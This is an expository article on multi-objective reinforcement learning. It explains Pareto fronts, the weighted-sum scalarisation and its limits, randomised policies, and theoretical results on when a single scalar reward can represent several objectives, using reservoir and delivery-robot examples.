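# Reinforcement learning and planning under competing objectives

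## Agents with several objectives: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning and planning are methods for making a sequence of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next one. In the standard methods, an agent, meaning the program or machine that acts, maximises a single number called the reward. But many tasks have no single number to maximise. A doctor wants a treatment to work and to have few side effects. The operator of a dam wants to irrigate fields, generate electricity and keep the lakeshore from flooding. Each of these goals is called an objective and is measured by its own number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning are for tasks where objectives conflict, so that improving one makes another worse.

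The dam is a good example because engineers have worked on it for decades and the conflict is easy to see. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water in winter and spring and release it in the growing season. People on the shore want the level low enough that a wet month does not flood them. The operator also uses the water to generate electricity. In *A multiobjective reinforcement learning approach to water resources systems operation*, Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2013) call such objectives "conflicting and noncommensurable". They are noncommensurable because lost crops, flooded houses and megawatt-hours share no natural unit.

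### One reward: the Markov decision process

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \mu, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states. For a dam, the state could be the amount of water in store.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as the amount to release.
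- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there (this is what "Markov" means).
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step.
- $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. It may be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, and the discounted return is their sum, with later rewards shrunk:

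$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. Chance plays a part in most problems, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a policy is the return it produces on average, $V^\pi = \mathbb{E}[G_0 \mid \pi]$, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the same average for a start in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, on which most solution methods rest:

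$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, s_t = s,\ \pi \,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The value of a state is the expected reward from the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equation holds because rewards add up over time, a property that some ways of combining objectives destroy. With a single reward and finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that does at least as well as any other from every state and needs neither randomness nor memory of the past. Solving the MDP therefore means finding such a policy.

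### Several rewards: the multi-objective MDP

A multi-objective MDP changes one item in the tuple. The reward becomes a list of numbers, $\mathbf{R}(s,a,s') \in \mathbb{R}^d$, one for each of $d$ objectives. The value of a policy then becomes a list as well, the value vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi, \mu\Big]$$

A simplified reservoir has all the parts of a multi-objective decision problem. In the version in Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli's *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems* (2012), the state $x_t$ is the amount of water stored, the action $u_t$ is the amount released, and a random inflow $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, averaging 40 units, arrives at each step. The next state is the water left after the release plus the inflow, $x_{t+1} = x_t - u_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. The dam cannot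 release more than it holds, and it must release anything above 100 units. The two rewards are at most zero. The flood reward is minus the amount by which the new level exceeds 50, and the irrigation reward is minus the amount by which the release falls short of a demand of 50.

Suppose the reservoir holds 80 units and 40 flow in. Releasing 50 meets the demand in full but leaves 70 behind the dam, 20 over the flood threshold, so the reward vector (flood, irrigation) is (−20, 0). Releasing 70 leaves 50 behind the dam and improves the reward vector to (0, 0), but it sends 20 units downstream that no field needed. Because average inflow is 40 and demand is 50, those units will be missing later. The conflict between the objectives therefore appears in the value vectors of whole policies, but may not appear in the rewards for a single step. An agent that optimizes only irrigation releases exactly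 50 whenever it can, and one that optimizes only flood control empties the reservoir at every step.

The modeler partly decides how many objectives a problem has. MO-Gymnasium's *Water-Reservoir*, a ready-made reservoir problem for testing algorithms, offers up to four rewards, for upstream flooding, the shortfall in water supply, the shortfall in hydropower and downstream flooding. By default, it returns only the first two. The list can also change once people see results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a traffic-control agent that treats pollution as one objective until someone maps the results and finds high levels around a school. It then makes sense to split pollution into two objectives, one for the city and one for sensitive places.

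A planning agent computes a policy from known transition probabilities and rewards, whereas a reinforcement learning agent does not know these and has to learn from its own trial and error or from a batch of records. Castelletti and colleagues applied both approaches to the simplified reservoir. Their planning method used the exact inflow distribution and a grid of 156 storage levels, 161 releases and 81 inflows. Their learning method estimated how good each release was in each state using only samples, up to 10,000 of them, each recording a storage level, a release, the next storage level and the rewards. For real dams, they favour recorded or simulated data because experiments on a working dam would take too long, be too expensive and do too much harm to the people who depend on it.

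Planning often gives the exact value vector of a policy, while learning gives an estimate that may be noisy or systematically wrong. Hayes and colleagues advise evaluating learned policies separately and thoroughly before anyone chooses between them.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

With one objective, any two policies have an order: from a given start, one has the higher value or they tie. With value vectors that is no longer so, and the most that comes for free is Pareto dominance. Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

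$$\mathbf{V}^\pi \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \big(\forall i: V_i^\pi \ge V_i^{\pi'}\big) \wedge \big(\exists i: V_i^\pi > V_i^{\pi'}\big)$$

The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. None of them can be improved on one objective without a loss on another. The definitions are stable, but the terms vary slightly. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a recent paper on learning algorithms, uses the same test of dominance. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) uses "Pareto set" for the policies and "Pareto front" for their value vectors, while many other writers use "front" for both.

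For example, a delivery robot might have two objectives, speed and safety, and four policies to choose from. Each policy has a score for each objective, and higher scores are better. A policy gives the same result on every run, so its value vector is its pair of scores.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

B scores higher than D on both speed (4 against 3) and safety (4 against 3), so B dominates D. In each of the other five pairs, one policy is faster and the other is safer, so neither dominates the other. A, for example, is far faster than D but far less safe. The Pareto front therefore consists of A, B and C.

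Dominance is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs of policies and leaves others unranked. Better measurement would not rank the remaining pairs, since the scores of A, B and C are already exact. "The best policy" is undefined for this robot until someone adds information about how speed and safety compare.

Dominance can still be useful in practice, as the Hoa Binh dam in northern Vietnam shows. Castelletti and colleagues scored the dam's operation on hydropower (from 0 to 1) and on flooding downstream in Hanoi (from −1 to 0), with higher scores better on both. The dam's actual operation from 1995 to 2004 scored (0.292, −0.129). One of their policies, trained on river flows from 1957 to 1978, scored (0.299, −0.124) on the 1995–2004 flows. It dominates the historical operation because it produces slightly more power and slightly less flood damage. Another policy scored (0.335,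 −0.184), with more power but worse flooding, so neither it nor the historical operation dominates the other.

That first result deserves some caution because the margins are thin and the learned policy ran a simulated dam, not the real one. Dominance also depends on which objectives are included. If the operators were also serving a third purpose, and did so better than the learned policy would have, adding it as an objective would make the two incomparable again.

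### Utility functions

A utility function $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ turns a partial order into a full ranking by taking the list of results and returning one number to maximise. The best-known kind is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. Other utility functions are nonlinear. For example, a dam authority might care little about a few centimetres of water on the lakeside path but a great deal about the same rise once the water reaches the houses. A weighted sum can't represent this preference because it gives every centimetre the same weight.

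People rarely know their utility function in full, but it is nearly always safe to make the weak assumption that more of any objective, with the others unchanged, is better. Roijers and colleagues call utility functions with this property strictly monotonically increasing and remark that it is hard to think of a sensible exception. The assumption justifies discarding D, because B is better on both objectives and every such function therefore ranks B above D. The same reasoning removes every policy that lies off the Pareto front, but it gives no grounds to discard A, B or C, which are on the front.

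Even when the utility function is known, keeping separate values for each objective can help explain an agent's mistakes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that smashes a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower, which doesn't help the owner. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is an error in a value estimate, or estimated it correctly but avoided a risk the owner would have accepted, which is a fault in the utility function.

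### Who fixes the trade-off, in what form, and when

In ordinary practice, an engineer supplies the missing information by writing down rewards and penalties, training the agent, looking at what it does and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this hands engineers decisions that belong to others, such as a government in the case of a public reservoir. Osika and colleagues, for example, model four dams on the Nile, with monthly releases over 20 years and four objectives: the irrigation shortfalls in Egypt and in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and the power from Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The three countries' negotiations have stalled, and they are unlikely to accept an engineer's view of how much weight each objective should get.

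The information can also take different forms. It may be a weight for each objective, a more complicated utility function, a strict order of priority, or a limit, such as a flood risk that no policy may exceed. Roijers and colleagues point out that a limit works differently from an ordinary objective, since any policy that breaks it ranks below every policy that stays within all the limits, however well it does otherwise. There may also be no formula, in which case a person looks at the available policies and picks one.

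An agent needs only one policy if people settle the trade-off before it plans or learns. If they settle it afterwards, the agent has to prepare a set of policies that covers the choices they might make, which takes more computation. Waiting can be worth the extra computation. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that balances travel time against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Replanning every morning may be infeasible, but the operator can prepare a set of plans once and then look up the right one for each day's price.

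In other cases, nobody ever states the relative value of the objectives as a number. A new train line might improve the same transport system but spoil a beautiful view, and a committee may find it much easier to choose between actual plans than to put a number on the view beforehand. Hayes and colleagues give an example of the choices such a committee could be offered. After 30 rounds of training on a dam with two objectives, flooding and water demand, the final batch of 50 policies contained 11 that none of the others dominated. They also describe cases that fall between stating preferences before training and choosing a policy afterwards. A journey planner can question the traveller while it is still learning, because few people can say in advance what comfort is worth to them. A defence ministry buying equipment over 15 years will see governments and their priorities change, so it needs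 policies ready for preferences that nobody holds yet.

The least demanding arrangement, and a very common one, is an engineer who picks one weight for each objective before training starts.

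## Adding the objectives up with fixed weights

Researchers also call the weighted sum linear scalarisation, because it turns a list of numbers into a single number, or scalar. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it as the most common way to combine objectives.

### The method

The engineer first chooses a weight for each objective. By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, so with two objectives, one gets a weight of $w$ and the other gets $1-w$. At every step, the program multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results. The engineer then runs an ordinary single-objective algorithm on the total.

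When the reservoir held 80 units and 40 flowed in, releasing 50 gave the reward vector (flood, irrigation) = (−20, 0). With a weight of 0.7 on floods and 0.3 on irrigation, the combined reward is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 0 = −14. The algorithm receives only this total, which doesn't show whether the loss came from flooding or dry fields.

A weight acts as an exchange rate that sets how much one unit of an objective adds to the total. In some tasks that exchange rate already exists. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that produces several minerals, where each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral and each weight is that mineral's price. The weighted sum is then the market value of everything the mine produces, which is what the owner wants to maximise. The weights are harder to justify for wind farms. Operators often combine power output and turbine wear using weights based on their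 own experience, but Hayes and colleagues note that the relation between how a turbine runs and what its maintenance costs is probably complicated.

### Why an ordinary algorithm can solve it

The engineer wants the policy whose value vector has the highest weighted sum, but the algorithm receives weighted rewards one step at a time. The two problems have the same solution because expectation is linear:

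$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Big]$$

The left-hand side applies the weights once, to the finished value vector, while the right-hand side applies them to the reward at every step. The two sides are equal because multiplying by a fixed weight gives the same answer before or after adding up the steps, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The right-hand side is the value of the policy in an ordinary MDP with the reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$, so the Bellman equation holds and some optimal policy needs neither randomness nor memory. A utility function that squares a reward, or ignores it below a threshold, can give different answers before and after adding up the steps.

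The method is popular mainly because it makes standard algorithms usable. Luo and Pappas (2026) point out in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that it allows the problem to be solved with standard dynamic programming and reinforcement learning. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same case for methods that train neural networks, where the only change is to combine the rewards beforehand.

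If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

The guarantee of Pareto optimality can fail when a weight is zero. Qiu and colleagues give an example that includes two options scoring (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first objective, the two tie at 0.8, so an algorithm may return (0.8, 0.2) even though the other option dominates it.

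### Policies that no weight selects

Every policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights is on the Pareto front, but a policy on the front may not maximize the sum for any choice of weights.

The delivery robot shows this. Its policies on the front were A with (speed, safety) = (10, 0), B with (4, 4) and C with (0, 10). With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, A scores $10w$ and C scores $10(1-w)$. B scores $4w + 4(1-w)$, which is 4 whatever the weight.

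| Weight on speed | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | C |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | C |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4 | 5.1 | C |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4 | 4.9 | A |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | A |

The better of A and C always scores at least 5, so B never has the highest score. As the weight on speed rises past 0.5, the robot switches directly from the safest policy to the fastest. No weight from 0 to 1 gives the owner a robot that is both moderately fast and moderately safe.

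A plot with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis shows why. Speed and safety add up to 10 everywhere on the straight line from A to C, while B's scores add up to 8, so B lies on the side of the line nearer the origin. For any given weights, the points with equal weighted scores also form a straight line, and changing the weights changes its tilt. The best policy is the last one this line touches as it slides outwards. Whatever the tilt, that policy is A or C, or both together when $w = 0.5$.

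If B scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie outside the line from A to C and would have the highest weighted sum for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum therefore finds the policies where the front bulges outwards and misses those where it bends inwards. With the robot's original scores, A and C form a convex coverage set, a set that contains a best policy for every choice of weights.

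Someone may prefer a policy like B. Roijers and colleagues extend their mining example with three sites. One has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. If the amounts there are small enough, no pair of prices makes it the best choice, so an owner who picks it must be using a utility function other than a weighted sum.

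Such jumps also occur in other problems. Plotted against $w$, this robot's best weighted score falls from 10 to 5 and then rises back to 10, in a straight line each way. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best weighted score is always convex and made up of straight pieces. Along each piece one policy can stay optimal while the weights change, and at each corner the best policy switches.

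Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), measured how many solutions a weighted sum can miss. They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine collects one treasure. Treasures farther away are worth more, but each step subtracts a point. Ten solutions are on the Pareto front, which bends inwards, so the eight between the extremes are all in B's position. They trained an agent with 11 settings of the weights, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum ended up with only the two extreme solutions. An algorithm that learns a whole set of trade-offs at once, without weights, found nine of the ten.

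Hypervolume, a common summary measure, showed little of this difference. It is the area that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. The two extreme solutions scored 777.7, which is 97% of the complete front's 801.8. Anyone who looked only at that figure would think the weighted sum had found nearly the whole front.

The same paper also reports results on Four-Room, a larger task in which the agent collects three kinds of objects. There, 64 settings of the weights led to at most 14 different solutions. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows the true front for that task. Some settings may have failed because the agent had not learned well enough, which is a different problem from the one in the robot example.

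### Outcomes do not follow weights in proportion

Changing a weight can change the result by a much larger or smaller proportion, so a weight of 0.6 on speed does not mean that 60% of the effort goes to speed. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to double the average output of a power system. Doubling the reward for power may increase output by far more than that, or not at all. In the robot's case, doubling the weight on speed from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves speed at 0, while doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6 raises speed from 0 to 10.

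*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) works through an exact example with a single decision. The agent maximises a task reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the distribution of outcomes an action produces with the designer's preferred distribution, which gives the first of two outcomes probability 3/4 and the second 1/4.

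One action matches these preferences exactly. It has a penalty of zero, but it also earns no task reward, so its total is 0. The other action earns a task reward of 1 but always produces the second outcome. Its penalty is $\log(1 / \tfrac{1}{4}) = \log 4 \approx 1.386$, so its total is $1 - 1.386\beta$. The two totals are equal at

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log 4} \approx 0.72$$

The agent takes the action that earns the reward below this weight and the one that fits the preferences above it. Doubling $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.5 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.75 cuts the task reward from 1 to 0 and the penalty from 1.386 to 0. These results are calculated without any learning, so noise or poor training cannot explain the jump.

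Wu and colleagues also prove a condition under which the penalty leaves the original policy optimal. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in value between the best action and any alternative, and let $C_{\max}$ be the largest penalty possible in one step. The original policy stays optimal if

$$\frac{\beta\, C_{\max}}{1-\gamma} < \Delta$$

In the one-step example, $\gamma$ is 0 and the condition gives exactly the threshold of 0.72. In a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$, small penalties can add up over many steps, so the largest weight that the condition guarantees will not change behaviour is 100 times smaller for the same gap and maximum penalty. The condition is cautious, and behaviour may stay the same at much larger weights. Engineers can rarely use the condition, because the gap is usually unknown until someone has solved the task.

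If an algorithm finds the exact optimum, adding a penalty can never improve the original objective, but it may do so when an algorithm is still learning. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After two million training steps, it succeeded in 98% of attempts with a penalty for distance from the goal, weighted at 0.01, and in 90.5% without the penalty. The penalty may have helped the agent find its way before it had learned where the reward was, but the experiment did not test that explanation or compare the penalty with a simpler penalty. The figures are also averages of only three training runs.

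### Weights depend on units

Suppose we measure the robot's speed in a smaller unit, so that every speed score is ten times larger. A now scores (100, 0), while C still scores (0, 10). The switch from C to A now happens at $w = 1/11$, or about 0.09, instead of $w = 0.5$. A weight of 0.2 on speed used to produce the safest robot and now produces the fastest one, although neither the robot nor its owner's wishes have changed.

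Wu and colleagues make the same point about their penalty weight. If the task reward in their example were 10 instead of 1, the switch would come at about 7.2 instead of 0.72. They conclude that $\beta = 1$ has no general meaning as a balance between the two terms. The switch also depends on how the designer writes down the preferences. If the preferred probability of the second outcome were 1/1000 instead of 1/4, the penalty would rise to $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, and the switch would come at about 0.14.

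Market prices avoid the problem because they are stated per unit. When the mine's owner changes from kilos to tonnes, the price per unit rises by a factor of 1,000 and the total stays the same. Speed and safety have no such price. Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but equal weights are still no more neutral than any others, because each objective's effective weight depends on which best and worst cases are chosen. For example, if the robot's maker adds a policy with a speed of 20, every other policy's rescaled speed falls by half.

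### Mixing policies at random

Defenders of the weighted sum have a good answer to the complaint about B. Before each delivery, the robot can toss a fair coin and follow A on heads and C on tails. Its average result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, 10) = (5, 5)$$

This dominates B's (4, 4). The coin need not be fair, since any chance of A between 40% and 60% gives an average that beats B on both objectives. If the owner cares about averages and accepts a coin flip, they lose nothing when the weighted sum misses B.

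The answer holds well beyond this robot. Qiu and colleagues prove that in tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, the achievable value vectors fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, if policies may be random. Every policy on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some set of positive weights. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a convex coverage set of non-random policies is enough whenever randomising is allowed, because mixtures of its members can produce the rest of the front.

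Luo and Pappas work out the geometry for tasks scored by their average cost per step. Each corner of the solid corresponds to a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. The agent can therefore reach any point on the edge between them by randomising only in that state. The odds depend on how often each policy visits it. If the first policy visits the state twice as often as the second and the designer wants a result halfway between theirs, the agent must choose the first policy's action two times in three, because after that action it returns to the state in half the time, on average.

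Even so, setting the weights isn't enough to get the compromise. At $w = 0.5$, A, C and every mixture of them score exactly 5, so the algorithm may well return plain A or plain C instead of the fair coin. At any other weight, either A or C alone scores highest. Someone has to choose the odds separately. Qiu and colleagues count this against the weighted sum, because a user can't get a particular compromise by changing the weights.

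An agent that makes the same decision repeatedly can also alternate between actions instead of choosing among them at random. Roijers and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2).

Flipping a coin or taking turns doesn't help when each run matters by itself. Over many deliveries the average score is (5, 5), but each delivery scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can make up for a late day with an early one, so only the average matters. The other pays a fine for each late arrival and needs a plan that works every morning.

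A patient usually goes through a course of treatment once. Roijers and colleagues say that choosing the treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object. Hayes and colleagues also rule out any dam policy that has some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto the town below, however good its average result.

In such cases B is worth considering again. An owner who judges each delivery by the worse of its two scores always gets 4 from B and 0 from the coin. B is the best policy available for that owner, but no choice of weights will produce it.

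## What a single reward can and cannot express

No weighted sum of the speed and safety scores selects the delivery robot's policy B, but a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. An engineer could ignore those scores and assign any number to each action in each state. Researchers disagree about whether one freely chosen number per step can do everything that several numbers can.

### The dispute over scalar reward

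The reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe it as a background assumption of the whole field.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, natural and artificial. They held that one scalar reward can represent a weighted mix of objectives, a balance between sooner and later results, and an attitude to risk. They regarded methods designed specifically for multiple objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases. Such solutions do not usually generalise, they argued, while a solution to the general problem would also cover the special cases.

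In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote and dispute these passages. They point out that Silver and his colleagues' own examples have several objectives. A squirrel could be maximising its survival time or its number of offspring, or minimising pain, and a kitchen robot could be maximising healthy eating or its user's approval. With a scalar reward, the designer must drop all but one of these objectives or combine them. Combining them with weights misses some policies, and no scalar can represent a strict order of priority. An agent that has observed only the total also has little information for adapting when its user's priorities change, whereas an agent that observed each objective separately can learn about all of them in advance. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that generality favours lists of rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so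 methods for lists also work for single rewards, but the reverse does not hold.

Each side therefore claims to have the general case. Which side is right depends partly on what a single reward can represent, a question that several mathematical results help answer.

### Which rankings a single reward can reproduce

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a criterion that ranks policies by their value vectors can be replaced by a single Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. The reward must rank every pair of policies, including stochastic policies, as the criterion does. The rest of the problem, including the discount factor, stays the same.

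Their first theorem is that if any such reward exists, then some weighted sum of the original rewards also works:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones. If no choice of weights reproduces a full ranking, no other Markov reward can reproduce it either.

Suppose the robot makes a single choice for each delivery among A, with (speed, safety) = (10, 0), B with (4, 4) and C with (0, 10), and its owner judges a policy by the lower of its two average scores. A and C both get 0, B gets 4, and a fair coin toss between A and C gets 5 because it averages (5, 5). A single reward would assign one number to each option, and the coin toss would earn the average of the numbers for A and C, which can't be higher than both. So no single reward can rank the coin toss above both A and C, as this owner does.

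The general proof extends this reasoning to many states. For each policy $\pi$, let $m_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The value of the policy under any Markov reward is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, m_\pi(s,a)$$

The single reward's value is a linear function of the frequencies $m_\pi$, and so is the value of each original objective. If two policies tie on every objective, the criterion ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal values. Because random policies are available, the possible frequencies fill a solid region. Any small change in the frequencies that leaves every objective's value the same must therefore leave the single reward's value the same. The only linear functions with this property are weighted sums of the objectives' values, possibly plus a constant.

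Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four criteria that someone might reasonably want:

- **Max-min:** rank policies by their lowest value on any objective.
- **Threshold-counting:** set a threshold for each objective and rank policies by how many they reach.
- **Limit:** require the first objective to reach a set level, and rank the policies that do so by the second. Policies that fall short rank lower, in order of their first objective.
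- **Lexicographic:** rank policies by the first objective, and use the next one only to break ties.

The criteria give different rankings of the robot's policies when applied to average scores:

| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Max-min | Coin toss, B, then A and C tied |
| Threshold-counting (at least 4 on each) | B and coin toss tied, then A and C tied |
| Limit (safety at least 4, then speed) | Coin toss, B, C, A |
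| Lexicographic (safety first) | C, coin toss, B, A |

None of these criteria reduces to a weighted sum, except in trivial cases, such as when one objective is always the lowest or every policy meets the limit.

However small the weight on speed, a weighted sum can't express a lexicographic preference in which speed only breaks ties in safety. Weights of 0.01 on speed and 0.99 on safety do rank C, B and A in the right order. But suppose the robot follows A on 60.1% of deliveries and C on the rest. Its average speed and safety scores are (6.01, 3.99), so an owner who puts safety first prefers B, which has a safety score of 4. The weighted sum ranks the mixture higher, at 4.0102 against 4 for B. With a smaller weight on speed, some other mixture with a safety score even closer to 4 causes the same reversal.

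### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem about group preferences that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group ranks lotteries, meaning chances of different outcomes, by expected utility, and that the group does the same. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

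If we replace the members with objectives and the outcomes with trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions), we get something close to Skalse and Abate's theorem. They still needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and preferences over every possible lottery, whereas an agent may face infinitely many trajectories and can produce only the lotteries that some policy leads to.

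Harsanyi's theorem also gives defenders of the weighted sum an argument. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) sets out John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. One of them, independence, says that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions.

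The owner who applies max-min to averages breaks this rule. They prefer B, which scores 4, to A, which scores 0. Mixing each half and half with C reverses that preference, because the mixture of B and C averages (2, 7) and scores 2, while the mixture of A and C averages (5, 5) and scores 5. A defender of scalar reward can reply that the owner's criterion is at fault and that no reward should have to reproduce it.

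The owner can reasonably reply that independence is most convincing when only one branch of a lottery will happen, because what might have happened on the other branch then seems irrelevant. Over hundreds of deliveries, both branches happen, and the safe deliveries make up for the fast ones. Pitis acknowledges that independence is a disputed axiom.

### Objectives with different discount factors

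Even if we accept all of these axioms, a single Markov reward may not work. Skalse and Abate assume that every objective has the same discount factor, but some objectives matter mainly now and others mainly later. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of an animal that must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days.

Pitis shows the difficulty with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

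| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It puts off work every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

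Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He adds a requirement of dynamic consistency, which means that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no way of combining them into a Markov reward satisfies both this requirement and Harsanyi's assumptions. If they share a discount factor, a weighted sum satisfies both, and Pitis regards his results as justifying its use in that case.

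His solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. Work and play both start with a weight of 1. On the second day, work has a weight of 0.9 and play has 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan and works.

The combined reward is no longer Markov in the original states, because the same action earns a different amount on different days. The agent can handle this by storing one extra number for each objective, which is far more practical than storing the whole history. With 10 states and 5 actions, Pitis's formula for the number of possible histories gives about $15^{20}$, or $3 \times 10^{23}$, after 20 steps.

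Consistency creates an ethical problem when the agent serves people over a long time. The first day's preferences determine what happens on every later day, so a later generation would be bound by the wishes of an earlier one. Pitis suggests gradually giving old preferences less weight, which sacrifices some consistency so that later preferences can have an influence.

### Picking the best policy or ranking them all

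A single reward can still select B if the engineer gives the robot 0 for choosing B and −1 for choosing A or C. Skalse and Abate note that the same method works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state. The reward is 0 for the action that policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. The policy is then optimal, and any policy that acts differently in a state it can reach does worse.

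This trick is compatible with their theorem because the theorem is about ranking all policies correctly, while the trick only ranks the right one first. The dispute over scalar reward is therefore largely about which of these "express" should mean.

A scalar reward can express a great deal if we judge it only by which policy it ranks best. An agent follows one policy in the end, and if that is the right one, how the reward ranks the others seems not to matter. But to write such a reward, the engineer must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what the agent was supposed to work out.

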